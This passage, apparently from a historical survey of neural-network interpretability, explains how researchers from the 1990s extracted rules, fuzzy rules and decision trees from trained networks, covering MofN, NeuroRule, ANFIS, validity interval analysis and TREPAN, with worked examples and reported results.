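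In some tests, the extracted rules were more accurate than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik suspected that the networks had overfitted, or picked up chance patterns in the training examples, and that MofN removed some of these patterns along with the small weights. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant. This supports their explanation. It also means that the rules were accurate partly because they did not describe the network exactly.

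Further tests on artificial problems showed how much the results depended on the starting rules. In one problem, the correct rule was "exactly two of these six conditions are true", which takes 15 conjunctive rules to express but only one rule with two m-of-n parts. Towell and Shavlik altered the correct rule in 15 ways and built a network from each version. In seven of the 15 cases, the network could not learn its training examples, and extraction then rarely recovered the correct rule. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the possible cases. When a network built from an altered rule did learn its training examples, MofN usually found the correct rule.

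MofN's developers acknowledged another limitation. The method needed weights that fell into groups, and a network with random starting weights generally didn't have them after training. Craven and Shavlik later extended the method to ordinary networks, but they had to change the cost function so that training would pull the weights into groups.

### Matching weights to templates

McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky also changed the training. In what they called the "connectionist scientist game", their program periodically compared a unit's weights with a set of templates, each corresponding to a rule, and adjusted the weights to fit the best-matching template. Training then continued from the adjusted weights.

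Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, explain how such a template works. For the rule "2 of {x1, not x2, x3, x4}", the weights are p, −p, p and p, and the threshold term is −0.5p, for any positive p. If x1 is on and the other inputs are off, two conditions hold and the net input is 0.5p, so the unit is on. If all inputs are off, only "not x2" holds and the net input is −0.5p, so the unit is off.

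McMillan's templates covered only rules with at most two conditions and no negation. Alexander and Mozer wanted to allow any m-of-n rule, but a unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 of these, and one with 20 has over 46 billion. They found that very few need checking if the inputs take the values −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. For a rule with n conditions, only the n largest weights, ignoring their signs, can give the best match. The sign of the threshold term b rules out many values of m. This leaves 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20. For each one, the program calculates the value of p that brings the template closest to the actual weights:

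p = (Σ|w_i| + (1 + n − 2m) b) / (n + (1 + n − 2m)²)

The sum covers the n weights in the template. The program then chooses the template with the smallest remaining distance.

The seven-connection unit from the MofN example illustrates the procedure. Recoding its inputs as −1 and +1, without changing what the unit computes, halves the weights to 3.05 and 0.55 and makes the threshold term 0.35. For 2 of {A, C, F}, the formula gives p = 9.15/3 = 3.05. The squared distance between template and weights is about 4.6% of the squared length of the weight vector, and no other template comes as close. The template method extracts the same rule as MofN but needs no training examples.

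On real data, whether the network or the rules were more accurate depended on the problem. When predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, the network was right in 95.7% of new cases and the rules in 95.9%. When classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant, the network was right in 95.8% and the rules in 95.2%. Under a typical set of rules, a tumour was classified as malignant if it met at least four of one list of eight conditions and at least three of another list of six, with conditions such as "thickness above 3". To get rules of this kind, Alexander and Mozer allowed only positive weights into the hidden units and briefly retrained the output unit after extracting the hidden units' rules.

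Results on the promoter problem were less favourable. The network reached 94.2% but the rules only 87.6%, compared with the 93–96% that Alexander and Mozer cite for Towell and Shavlik. However, Alexander and Mozer's method produced a single rule, which required at least 5 of 13 specified nucleotides. They argued that weighted sums like those from MofN could be too detailed for people to reason about, and that both methods had their uses. A biologist looking for the general pattern might prefer the single rule, but it would be a poor basis for checking the network, since it got about twice as many new sequences wrong as the network did.

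### Pruning the network first

Another way to make a network readable was to remove most of it. Setiono and Liu (1995) reported in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* that rules extracted from networks could match those from decision trees in accuracy and number. *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 2017; first published in 1995) works through an example of the method.

Training begins with more hidden units than the problem should need. A penalty in the cost function pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, and the program then removes connections whose removal can have little effect on the output. Let w be the weight from an input to a hidden unit and v the weight from that hidden unit to an output. With inputs between 0 and 1, removing the first connection changes the output unit's net input by at most |vw|. The slope of the output's sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so its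 activation changes by at most |vw|/4. If the output for a correctly classified case is further than this from 0.5, the network still classifies the case correctly. The program retrains the network after each round of pruning and stops pruning when accuracy would fall below a chosen level, here 90%.

The example used 1,000 artificial records of people, with nine attributes such as age, salary and education. Group A consisted of people under 40 who earned 50,000 to 100,000, people aged 40 to 60 who earned 75,000 to 125,000, and people over 60 who earned 25,000 to 75,000. The network started with 87 inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. Lu and colleagues count 386 connections, although these layer sizes imply 356. After pruning, 17 connections remained, with seven inputs and three hidden units.

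The hidden units could still take any activation between −1 and 1. The program therefore grouped the activations that occurred in the training data and replaced each with its group's average, checking that the network stayed accurate. Two of the hidden units needed three values and the other needed two, which gave 18 combinations. Five of these led to Group A, and three rules covered them. The program then found which inputs produced each hidden value and substituted these conditions into the three rules. After removing an impossible combination, it had four rules, plus a default of Group B for everyone else.

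These rules described Group A exactly. C4.5rules, which turns C4.5's trees into rules, needed 18 rules for the same problem. But the network had an advantage because Lu and colleagues had divided salary into steps of 25,000 and age into steps of 10 before training, so its inputs already included all the correct boundaries. C4.5 had to find them in the data, and arrived at values such as 98,469 instead of 100,000. Across eight problems of this type, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on new records in three, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. Lu and colleagues point out that stopping the pruning earlier would have kept the networks more accurate but made the rules more complicated.

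After pruning, a hidden unit sometimes still had too many inputs. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) addressed this by training a small new network to predict that unit's grouped activations, pruning it, and repeating the process until every hidden unit had few inputs. Setiono reported reasonably compact and accurate rules for problems from molecular biology and signal processing.

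The original method also required yes-or-no inputs, so somebody had to divide measurements such as age into intervals beforehand. Setiono and Liu removed this requirement in NeuroLinear by allowing conditions that are weighted sums of several inputs. Using data on 297 heart patients, they pruned a network to two hidden units and ten connections, then extracted two rules and a default that matched the network's 80% accuracy on new patients. There were few rules, but they were hard to read. For one group of patients, they reduce to "no heart disease if C4 + 21.87 × C10 is at most 90.07", where C4 and C10 are two of the patient's measurements. In these data, C4 is never below 94 and C10 is never negative, so the rule never applies and every patient in the group gets a positive diagnosis. A reader would notice this only by comparing the rule with the range of the data.

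### Explaining a specially prepared network

By the mid-1990s, many decompositional methods required a particular kind of network or training. Blasig used a cost function that pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit could be translated directly into one rule. Other researchers built networks from fuzzy rules, or from units that respond only to a small region of the inputs, so they didn't need to search for rules.

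Craven, whose thesis presents a pedagogical alternative, objects that these methods avoid the original problem, because changing a network's structure or training also changes what it tends to learn. If an ordinary network is the best predictor for some task, extracting rules from a different, more readable network doesn't explain the one people want to use. Even methods that don't change training usually assume that hidden units act like switches, but Craven notes that units in trained networks often use intermediate activations. Extracting rules for each hidden unit also produces more rules as a network grows, even if the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

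The objection matters less to someone who is building a system from scratch and already has good rules. Shavlik reports that knowledge-based networks predicted better than ordinary ones when examples were scarce, so using a specially built network in the promoter experiment did not sacrifice accuracy. But a hospital that wanted to check a trained network it already had could not use KBANN, weight templates or pruning during training without replacing that network.

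## Fuzzy rule networks that were designed to be read, from 1991

From about 1991, some researchers built networks whose units stood for if-then rules before training began, so nobody had to search the weights for rules afterwards. Most of these were neuro-fuzzy systems, which combine fuzzy logic with neural network training. The fuzzy rules came from control engineering. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, trace them to a controller that Mamdani built in the 1970s for a steam engine and boiler, using rules obtained from experienced operators. Engineers later used similar controllers for the Sendai subway, container cranes and elevators. They usually had to tune the rules by trial and error, and neural network training could tune them from data instead.

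### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary. If "hot" means above 30 °C, then 30.1 °C is hot and 29.9 °C is not. In a fuzzy set, which Zadeh introduced in 1965, a membership function gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. If 30 °C belongs to "hot" with degree 0.75, the 0.75 expresses how well the word fits a known temperature, not a probability. Jang and Sun acknowledge that this judgment is subjective, and that two people may draw quite different curves for "cold".

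A made-up fan controller shows how fuzzy rules produce a number. Membership in "hot" rises in a straight line from 0 at 15 °C to 1 at 35 °C, while membership in "cool" falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. Membership in "humid" rises from 0 at 20% humidity to 1 at 80%, and membership in "dry" falls correspondingly. At 30 °C and 56% humidity, the air is hot to degree 0.75, cool to 0.25, humid to 0.6 and dry to 0.4. A rule's firing strength is the product of the degrees of its conditions:

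| Rule | Firing strength | Fan speed in the rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| If cool and dry | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0% | 0 |
| If cool and humid | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 30% | 4.5 |
| If hot and dry | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 50% | 15 |
| If hot and humid | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 100% | 45 |

The output is the average of the four speeds, weighted by firing strength. The strengths add up to 1, so the fan runs at 64.5%. All four rules contribute, and the speed changes smoothly with the weather. The designer also has to choose how to calculate "and". This example multiplies the two degrees. Taking the smaller one, another common choice, gives 58.3%.

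In a Sugeno model, each rule concludes with a number or a formula. In Mamdani's older type, each rule concludes with a fuzzy set, such as "fast", so the controller needs an extra step to turn the combined result into one speed.

### ANFIS layer by layer

In 1993, Jang presented ANFIS, short for adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, which carries out the calculation of a Sugeno model in five layers of units. For two inputs x and y, Jang and Sun describe the layers as follows:

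1. Each unit computes the degree to which one input belongs to one fuzzy set A, for example with the bell-shaped curve μ_A(x) = 1 / (1 + |(x − c)/a|^(2b)). Here c is the centre of the curve, a its width and b the steepness of its sides.
2. Each unit computes the firing strength of one rule, w_i = μ_Ai(x) × μ_Bi(y).
3. Each unit divides one rule's strength by the total, v_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j.
4. Each unit multiplies this share by the rule's conclusion, v_i f_i, where f_i = p_i x + q_i y + r_i.
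5. A single unit adds the results, f = Σ_i v_i f_i.

In the fan example, every p and q is zero and r is the speed in the table.

Only layers 1 and 4 have adjustable parameters. As long as the curves in layer 1 stay fixed, the output is a linear function of p, q and r, so each training case gives one linear equation. If A is the matrix of coefficients and t the list of correct outputs, the values that minimize the squared error are (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀt, if the inverse exists. The program computes these values, holds them fixed, and uses backpropagation to move a, b and c a small step in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats both steps. According to Jang and Sun, training would take ten times as long without the least-squares step.

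They tested ANFIS on the Mackey–Glass series, a chaotic sequence of numbers generated by a formula and used as a standard benchmark. The network had to predict a value six steps ahead from four earlier ones. With two fuzzy sets per input, it had 16 rules and 104 parameters. After training on 500 cases, its typical error on the next 500 was 0.7% of the standard deviation of the series. Jang and Sun cite earlier results of 2% for a backpropagation network with about 540 parameters and 4% for a polynomial.

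This was strong evidence that ANFIS predicts well. Jang and Sun did not test whether anyone could understand the 16 rules, which are harder to follow than their format suggests. Each rule has four conditions and a conclusion with five fitted numbers. The bell-shaped curves also never reach zero, so all 16 formulas contribute to every prediction.

### When a radial basis function network is a set of rules

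Some networks that nobody had designed as rule systems turned out to perform the same calculation. A hidden unit in a radial basis function network responds most strongly to one point, its centre, and more weakly the further an input lies from it. With two inputs, a centre at (c1, c2) and a width s, a common choice of activation is

exp(−[(x1 − c1)² + (x2 − c2)²] / s²) = exp(−(x1 − c1)² / s²) × exp(−(x2 − c2)² / s²)

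The right-hand side is the firing strength of a fuzzy rule, "if x1 is near c1 and x2 is near c2". Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, concluded that the two kinds of system compute the same function if five conditions hold:

- The network has one hidden unit for each rule.
- Each rule concludes with a constant.
- The membership functions within a rule are Gaussian curves, as above, with the same width.
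- The fuzzy system multiplies degrees to express "and".
- Both systems combine their results in the same way, by a weighted average or a weighted sum.

The result let researchers use training methods for one kind of system on the other. But Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, showed that training could make the network harder to read as rules. They started with a fuzzy system like the fan controller, with two inputs, four fuzzy sets and four rules, and converted it into a network with four hidden units. At first, the two units whose rules used "hot" had the same centre on the temperature axis. Training then moved each unit separately. The simplest fuzzy system equivalent to the trained network needed eight fuzzy sets, including two different definitions of "hot".

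Andersen and colleagues therefore argued that the equivalence held only if no two rules shared a membership function, which ruled out most fuzzy systems in use. They proposed keeping the hidden units on a grid. Training could move a grid line, but all the units on it had to move together and keep the same width for that input. They also allowed a different width for each input, since the original conditions forced every set in a shared grid to have the same width. In a reply printed with their letter, Jang wrote that the 1993 result covered only the calculation from input to output, not training. Both positions are consistent, but someone who wants to read a trained network needs Andersen and colleagues' stricter conditions.

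### Rewriting an ordinary network as fuzzy rules

Jang and Sun's result does not apply to most of the networks that critics called black boxes, because their sigmoid hidden units respond to every input on one side of a boundary and so have no centre. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) interpreted such networks so that they would "no longer be seen as black boxes". They showed that a network with one layer of sigmoid hidden units and a linear output computes exactly the same function as a set of fuzzy rules, one for each hidden unit.

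The proof depends on a property of the sigmoid σ. For any net input u, the ratio σ(u) / (1 − σ(u)) equals e^u, so adding two net inputs multiplies their ratios. If one defines a new operator on degrees of membership,

a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

then σ(u + v) = σ(u) ∗ σ(v). Benítez and colleagues called this operator "interactive or". It lets them split a hidden unit's weighted sum into one fuzzy condition per input, with a membership function σ(w_i x_i + θ/n) for input i out of n. The rule reads "if x1 is A1 i-or x2 is A2 i-or … i-or xn is An, then the output is β", where β is the weight from the hidden unit to the output. The network's answer is the sum of the rules' conclusions, each multiplied by its firing strength.

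The translation has perfect fidelity and works on an already trained network, unlike most of the other methods in this field. But the operator is hard to reason with. Two conditions that hold to degree 0.9 combine to 0.988, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, and a condition at 0.5 has no effect. Evidence for and against cancels out, as positive and negative weights do, so the reader has to consider every condition before knowing whether the rule applies. For the network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden units described earlier, the method gives 10 rules with 50 conditions each. A person could use such rules for a very small network. For a larger one, they contain the same weighted sums in a different notation and would not help the physician who could not follow the sums.

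### Fuzzy rules for diagnosis and classification

Hayashi's 1991 conference paper, *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules*, instead made only the inputs fuzzy. Three input units represented a blood test, and one, two or all three were on depending on how abnormal the result was. The hidden units had random weights that training never changed, so these units had no meaning to preserve. Training adjusted only the connections into the output units, each of which stood for a disease and could be true, false or unknown.

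To find a rule, Hayashi's program sets a few inputs and marks the rest as unknown. A unit's value is certain if the known part of its weighted sum is larger than the unknown part can be. For example, if the known inputs add up to 7 and the unknown ones have weights of 3 and −2, the total lies between 2 and 12, so the unit is true whatever the missing values are. If the output is still unknown, the program follows the largest weight to another input and adds that as a condition. The method is close to Gallant's range test, and Hayashi acknowledges Gallant's help. The program then labels each condition with a phrase such as "very important" or "moderately important", and the conclusion with one such as "possibly true".

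Hayashi used records of 536 patients with one of four liver and bile-duct disorders, including cirrhosis and gallstones. The inputs were the patient's sex and nine biochemical tests. On 163 patients kept out of training, the network was right in 75.5% of cases, compared with 65.0% for linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. It was right about every training patient, which suggests considerable overfitting. (Hayashi gives the number of training patients as 373 in one place and 345 in another.)

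The program extracted 48 rules, 12 for confirming a disease and 36 for excluding one. Hayashi reports an accuracy of 87.7% for a selection of 12 of the 48 but doesn't say whether it was measured on new patients, so the figure can't show that the rules were better than the network. Hayashi also doesn't report whether physicians interpreted "moderately important" as the program defined it.

NEFCLASS, by Nauck and Kruse, represents each rule as a hidden unit. A user first chooses the fuzzy sets for each input, such as "small", "medium" and "large". For each training case, the program finds the best-fitting set for each input and creates a rule from that combination if it doesn't already have one. It keeps the best rules and then adjusts the fuzzy sets to reduce errors. All rules that use "large" for the same input share one membership function, so the word still has the same meaning in all of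 them after training.

*Automatically Determine Initial Fuzzy Partitions* (Klawonn and Nauck, 2006) describes how such a classifier chooses a class. Each rule fires to the degree of its weakest condition, and each class receives the value of its strongest rule. If the two "hot" rules in the fan example stood for "on" and the two "cool" rules for "off", the values would be 0.6 and 0.25, and the answer would be "on". One rule is then enough to explain a decision, whereas in ANFIS the answer is an average over all rules. If a value is missing, the classifier treats the condition as fully met. This keeps the rule usable, but a patient with few test results could match many rules for lack of evidence against them.

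Andrews and Geva achieved a similar effect with sharp intervals instead of fuzzy words. Their networks use local response units, which combine pairs of sigmoids into what they call ridges. For an input x and a large enough k, the difference σ(k(x − c + b)) − σ(k(x − c − b)) is close to 1 when x lies between c − b and c + b, and close to 0 elsewhere. A hidden unit activates when the ridges for all its inputs are active, so it covers a box-shaped region of the data. According to *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, training keeps some weights fixed, and users can insert their own rules for training to refine.

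Andrews and Geva's extraction program, RULEX, only has to read off the edges of each box to produce an ordinary conjunctive rule, such as "if temperature is between 20 and 30 and humidity is between 40 and 60, then class 1". The number of rules depends on how well boxes fit the problem. If one class contains all cases where x1 is greater than x2, for example, its boundary is diagonal, and the network needs many small boxes to follow it.

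### How many rules a grid needs

The fan controller has a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets, so the same design with n inputs and k sets per input has k^n rules. Jang and Sun give the example of 10 inputs with two sets each, which requires 1,024 rules, a number they call prohibitively large. With three sets per input, it would require 59,049. The pneumonia network described earlier used 46 findings, which would require about 70 trillion rules with only two sets each.

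Jang and Sun discuss two ways to avoid this growth, but both make the labels harder to keep. A fuzzy decision tree divides the inputs step by step and needs far fewer rules, but it needs more fuzzy sets for each input, and these usually have no clear meaning such as "small" or "big". A scatter partition places rules only in regions where data occur. Each rule can then have its own membership functions, as in an unconstrained radial basis function network, and the reader has to learn a new definition of "hot" for every rule. If the 16 rules for the Mackey–Glass series did not share their sets, they would need 64 membership functions instead of eight.

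Leaving conditions out of rules works better for a reader. Hayashi's inputs allow 39,366 combinations of sex and degrees of abnormality, and a rule with conditions on only two tests covers thousands of them. NEFCLASS never creates more rules than there are training cases, and later versions also prune rules and inputs. But the rules can be this few and short only if most inputs don't matter for most decisions. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017), a critique from within the field, argues that standard fuzzy systems cannot easily capture complex dependencies among many inputs because their rules form a single layer.

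### Keeping the labels accurate

Even a few rules can mislead a reader. Basic ANFIS training reduces only the prediction error, so it can move "cool" above "hot" or make the two sets overlap almost completely. Suppose 30 °C belongs to both sets to degree 0.5, and least squares has produced the rules "if cool, then −400%" and "if hot, then 530%". The average is 65%, a sensible fan speed, although both rules are absurd. An engineer who checked the rules one by one would reject a controller that works, and could approve one whose rules look reasonable but combine badly.

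Designers proposed several restrictions. NEFCLASS can require the sets for an input to stay in order and keep overlapping with their neighbours. Andersen and colleagues proposed a grid that makes rules share their sets. *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Nauck, 2000) recommended that training change the fuzzy sets directly, without giving each rule an adjustable weight. A weight of 0.5 on a rule about hot weather has the same effect as using a version of "hot" that never exceeds 0.5 in that rule. The other rules still use the full version, so "hot" again has two meanings, and this time the membership functions don't show the difference.

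Every restriction removes some settings that might have fitted the data better. *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*, by Casillas, Cordón and colleagues, therefore describes interpretability and accuracy as contradictory requirements. The loss of accuracy varies, and a restriction that happens to suit the problem may cause none or even reduce overfitting. Pota and Esposito proposed an index that lets a designer control the trade-off between complexity and performance, and tried it on data about breast tumours. Such an index can count rules and conditions, but physicians have to judge whether the label "high" still matches what they mean by it.

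The 2017 critique concludes that fuzzy systems learned from data easily lose their interpretability, which was one of their main advantages. ANFIS is still available in standard engineering software, however. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, part of the documentation for its fuzzy logic toolbox, advises users to test the system on separate validation data and, if it has overfitted, to keep the membership functions with the lowest validation error. This protects predictive accuracy, but the selected functions can still have the wrong labels.

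## Learning rules and trees by querying the network, 1994 to 1999

Someone with an ordinary trained network cannot use a method that requires a specially built one. They can, however, use the network to label any case with almost no effort, including cases nobody has recorded, which gives them an advantage over anyone who learns from data alone.

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the function to learn is whatever the network computes. Earlier programs had searched through candidate rules. Craven and Shavlik's program could learn conjunctive or m-of-n rules from the training cases and from further queries to the network. In their experiments, it was more efficient than conventional search.

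The queries in this method still resembled the tests in the older searches. As Craven explains, the program chose a region of the input space, such as all cases with x1 on and x2 off, and had to determine whether the network put every case in that region into the same class. For a single unit, this can be done by calculating the lowest and highest possible sums. It is much harder with hidden units, and Thrun published one method for doing it in 1995.

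### Proving a rule by contradiction

Validity interval analysis, the method in Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), aims to extract rules that provably describe a network even when no hidden unit has a clear meaning of its own. It therefore writes no rules for individual units, which makes it pedagogical even though it uses all the weights.

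Each unit gets an interval [a, b] that its activation must lie in. A unit about which nothing is known gets [0, 1]. Take two neighbouring layers, and let x_k be the activation of unit k in the earlier one. If unit i in the later layer has the interval [a_i, b_i], one can undo the sigmoid σ to get limits on its net input:

σ⁻¹(a_i) ≤ Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i ≤ σ⁻¹(b_i)

These limits and the limits a_k ≤ x_k ≤ b_k are all linear in the activations x_k, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest values of a weighted sum under them. In the forward pass, the program uses this method to find the lowest and highest possible net input of each unit in the later layer, and narrows that unit's interval if it can. In the backward pass, it finds the lowest and highest possible activation of each unit in the earlier layer. It repeats both passes through all the layers. The intervals never widen,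 so the process converges. Sometimes no set of activations satisfies all the constraints, which means that the original intervals are inconsistent.

The program proves a rule by first assuming that it is false. Suppose the rule is "if the inputs lie within these ranges, then y", and the network predicts y when its output is above 0.5. The program restricts the inputs to those ranges and the output to between 0 and 0.5. If this leads to a contradiction, the network predicts y for every input within the ranges.

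The backward pass makes it possible to confirm that the small network's output is always on, which Gallant's range test could not do. The net inputs are 10x1 − 5 for hidden unit h1, 5 − 10x1 for hidden unit h2 and 10h1 + 10h2 − 4 for the output. The program lets x1 take any value from 0 to 1 and assumes that the output is at most 0.5, so the output's net input is at most 0. Then h1 + h2 is at most 0.4. Neither activation can be negative, so each is at most 0.4, which requires a net input of at most ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. This means that x1 is at most 0.46 for h1 and at least 0.54 for h2. No value of x1 meets both conditions, so the output must always be on. Gallant's test works only forwards from the inputs, so it cannot use the assumption about the output.

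The analysis never proves a false rule, but it can miss valid ones because it handles one pair of layers at a time. When it reaches the output layer, it has a range for each hidden unit's activation but no information about which combinations of activations can occur together.

Thrun's program could propose rules in two ways. It could start with a single case, which is a very narrow rule, and widen the range of each input in small steps for as long as the proof succeeded. It could also start with the rule "everything is in class y" and split the input space whenever the proof failed. Thrun also suggested taking candidate rules from a decision tree learned from the training data.

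### Safe positions for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a five-joint robot arm mounted on a table. A network with five hidden units had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. Some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table, and Thrun wanted rules that separated them from the safe ones.

Starting from one safe position, the program arrived at a simple rule: if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°, the position is safe. It had removed eight of the ten limits it started with, and the rule covers 17.1% of all joint positions. An engineer could remember a rule like this. But the program produced many more of them, for both safe and unsafe positions:

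| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun writes that 11 rules covered more than half the space on average, but in the table, whose figures come from the same paper, even 100 rules cover just under half. Either way, the first half was easier to cover than the rest, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved and each rule covers a box with straight sides. The program needed ever smaller boxes near the boundary and could never fill the space completely.

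Nobody will read 10,000 rules, but a computer could use them to check a planned movement. The rules are proved to hold for the network, but that doesn't guarantee they hold for the arm. If the network gives the wrong height for the tip in some position, a rule proved from it will contain the same error.

Thrun acknowledged that running linear programming many times could be slow, and doubted that compact, accurate rules exist for every network. Craven considered the method perhaps the most general available at the time, but objected that it had no efficient way to search for rules and often returned rules that were too specific.

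### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's next method, TREPAN, did not use proofs. They presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). The name alludes to an old operation for opening the skull, and Craven says it also stands for "Trees parroting networks". TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, querying it about one complete case at a time. This takes less computation than settling a question about a whole region of inputs, and it works for almost any model that assigns a class to a list of features. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN could describe other opaque models, a property shared by later methods of imitating a model.

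The result is a decision tree, which gives an answer for every possible input. Unlike Thrun's program, this one therefore doesn't have to search for inputs that its rules have missed. It can also stop growing the tree at whatever size the user is willing to read.

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It begins with a tree that consists of one leaf, and then repeatedly turns a leaf into a test with two new leaves below it. Ordinary tree learners finish one branch before starting the next, because they intend to grow the whole tree anyway. TREPAN expects to stop early, so it first expands the leaf where it can gain the most fidelity. It scores each leaf n by

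f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% of cases and agrees on 50% of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

Ordinary tree learners have fewer cases to learn from as the tree gets deeper. If a program starts with 272 heart patients, four even splits leave 17 on each branch, too few to choose the next test reliably. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating artificial cases and using the network to label them. In the 1996 experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

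An artificial case must satisfy every test on the path to its node and should resemble a real case. TREPAN therefore records how often each value of a feature occurs in the training data. For a continuous feature such as cholesterol, it places a narrow bell curve around each recorded value and adds the curves together. It then draws each feature's value separately.

Generating artificial cases takes an extra step when a path contains an m-of-n test, which Craven illustrates with two features. The number x1 lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and x2 is true half the time. To reach a certain node, a case must have x1 above 0.4 and pass the test "1 of {x1 below 0.6, x2 true}". The program first restricts x1 to the range from 0.4 to 1, where it has a 1/3 chance of being below 0.6, while x2 has a 1/2 chance of being true. It then chooses one of these two conditions to enforce,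 in proportion to their chances, so it chooses x2 three times out of five. Finally, it draws the remaining values freely. This method is quick but slightly inaccurate. It makes x2 true in 80% of the artificial cases, compared with 75% if one drew cases at random and kept only those that reached the node.

To choose a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the classes, using much the same measure as C4.5. It then tries adding conditions in two ways. If the current test is "2 of {a, b}", adding c gives either "2 of {a, b, c}", which is easier to pass, or "3 of {a, b, c}", which is harder. The program keeps the best addition and repeats the process until no addition helps. It never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path, because finding artificial cases that pass both could be very hard.

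A node stays a leaf if the program is confident that nearly all cases there belong to one class. Craven derives the number of cases this takes. If every case so far has the same class, the program needs

z²(1 − ε) / ε

of them, where ε is the share of exceptions it will tolerate and z depends on the confidence required. The 1996 experiments tolerated 5% of exceptions at 95% confidence, for which z is about 1.645 and the formula gives 52 cases. The user also sets a maximum number of tests for the whole tree, which was 15 in these experiments. In the thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 tests and the sample to 10,000 cases per node, and let the program return a smaller tree if that one matched the network better on cases set aside for the purpose.

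### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two programs that learn trees directly from data, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which also uses m-of-n tests. The data came from 303 heart patients, 468 DNA sequences that did or did not contain promoters, 20,000 DNA sequences that did or did not code for protein, and the votes of 435 members of the US Congress. The promoter set was larger and more complex than the 106 sequences that Towell and Shavlik had used. The accuracy and fidelity figures all come from cases that the programs had not seen.

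| | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
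| Tests in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests in ID2-of-3 tree | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| Conditions in TREPAN tree | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
| Conditions in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Conditions in ID2-of-3 tree | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of both other programs on all four problems, and the differences were statistically significant on all but promoters. They were never larger than the ID2-of-3 trees. On protein coding, TREPAN's tree was only about one percentage point more accurate than C4.5's, but it needed less than a quarter as many conditions. Craven had chosen problems on which networks beat tree learners, since otherwise there would be little reason to extract a tree from a network. The results therefore show what a user can recover when a network has an advantage, but provide little evidence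 of how often networks have one.

The trees described the promoter networks least well. Because there are only two classes, we can calculate from the three promoter percentages that the tree shared only about 40% of the network's mistakes, so someone who read the tree to find the network's errors would have missed most of them. Craven explains that these networks gave weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, which a small tree cannot do. The larger trees in the thesis reached 89.1% fidelity on promoters, but had about 105 conditions instead of 24.

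Craven prints one of the trees for heart disease. Its first test classifies a patient as "okay" if at least four of ten conditions hold. A physician would expect several of these, such as no chest pain brought on by exercise. But the list also includes typical angina, which is normally a warning sign, and a high fasting blood sugar. A physician would want to know why these count in the patient's favour. They might reflect how the hospital selected its patients, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, or they might be accidents of the network or of the search for m-of-n tests. The tree does not show which explanation is right, but it gives the physician something specific to investigate, unlike the network's weights and thresholds. Craven's heart networks had 267 of these on average.

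### Networks that other people had built

In the thesis, Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks whose developers had not planned for rule extraction. One, by Weigend and colleagues, predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Pruning had reduced its inputs from 69 to 20. Craven wanted to describe when it predicted a rise and when it predicted a fall.

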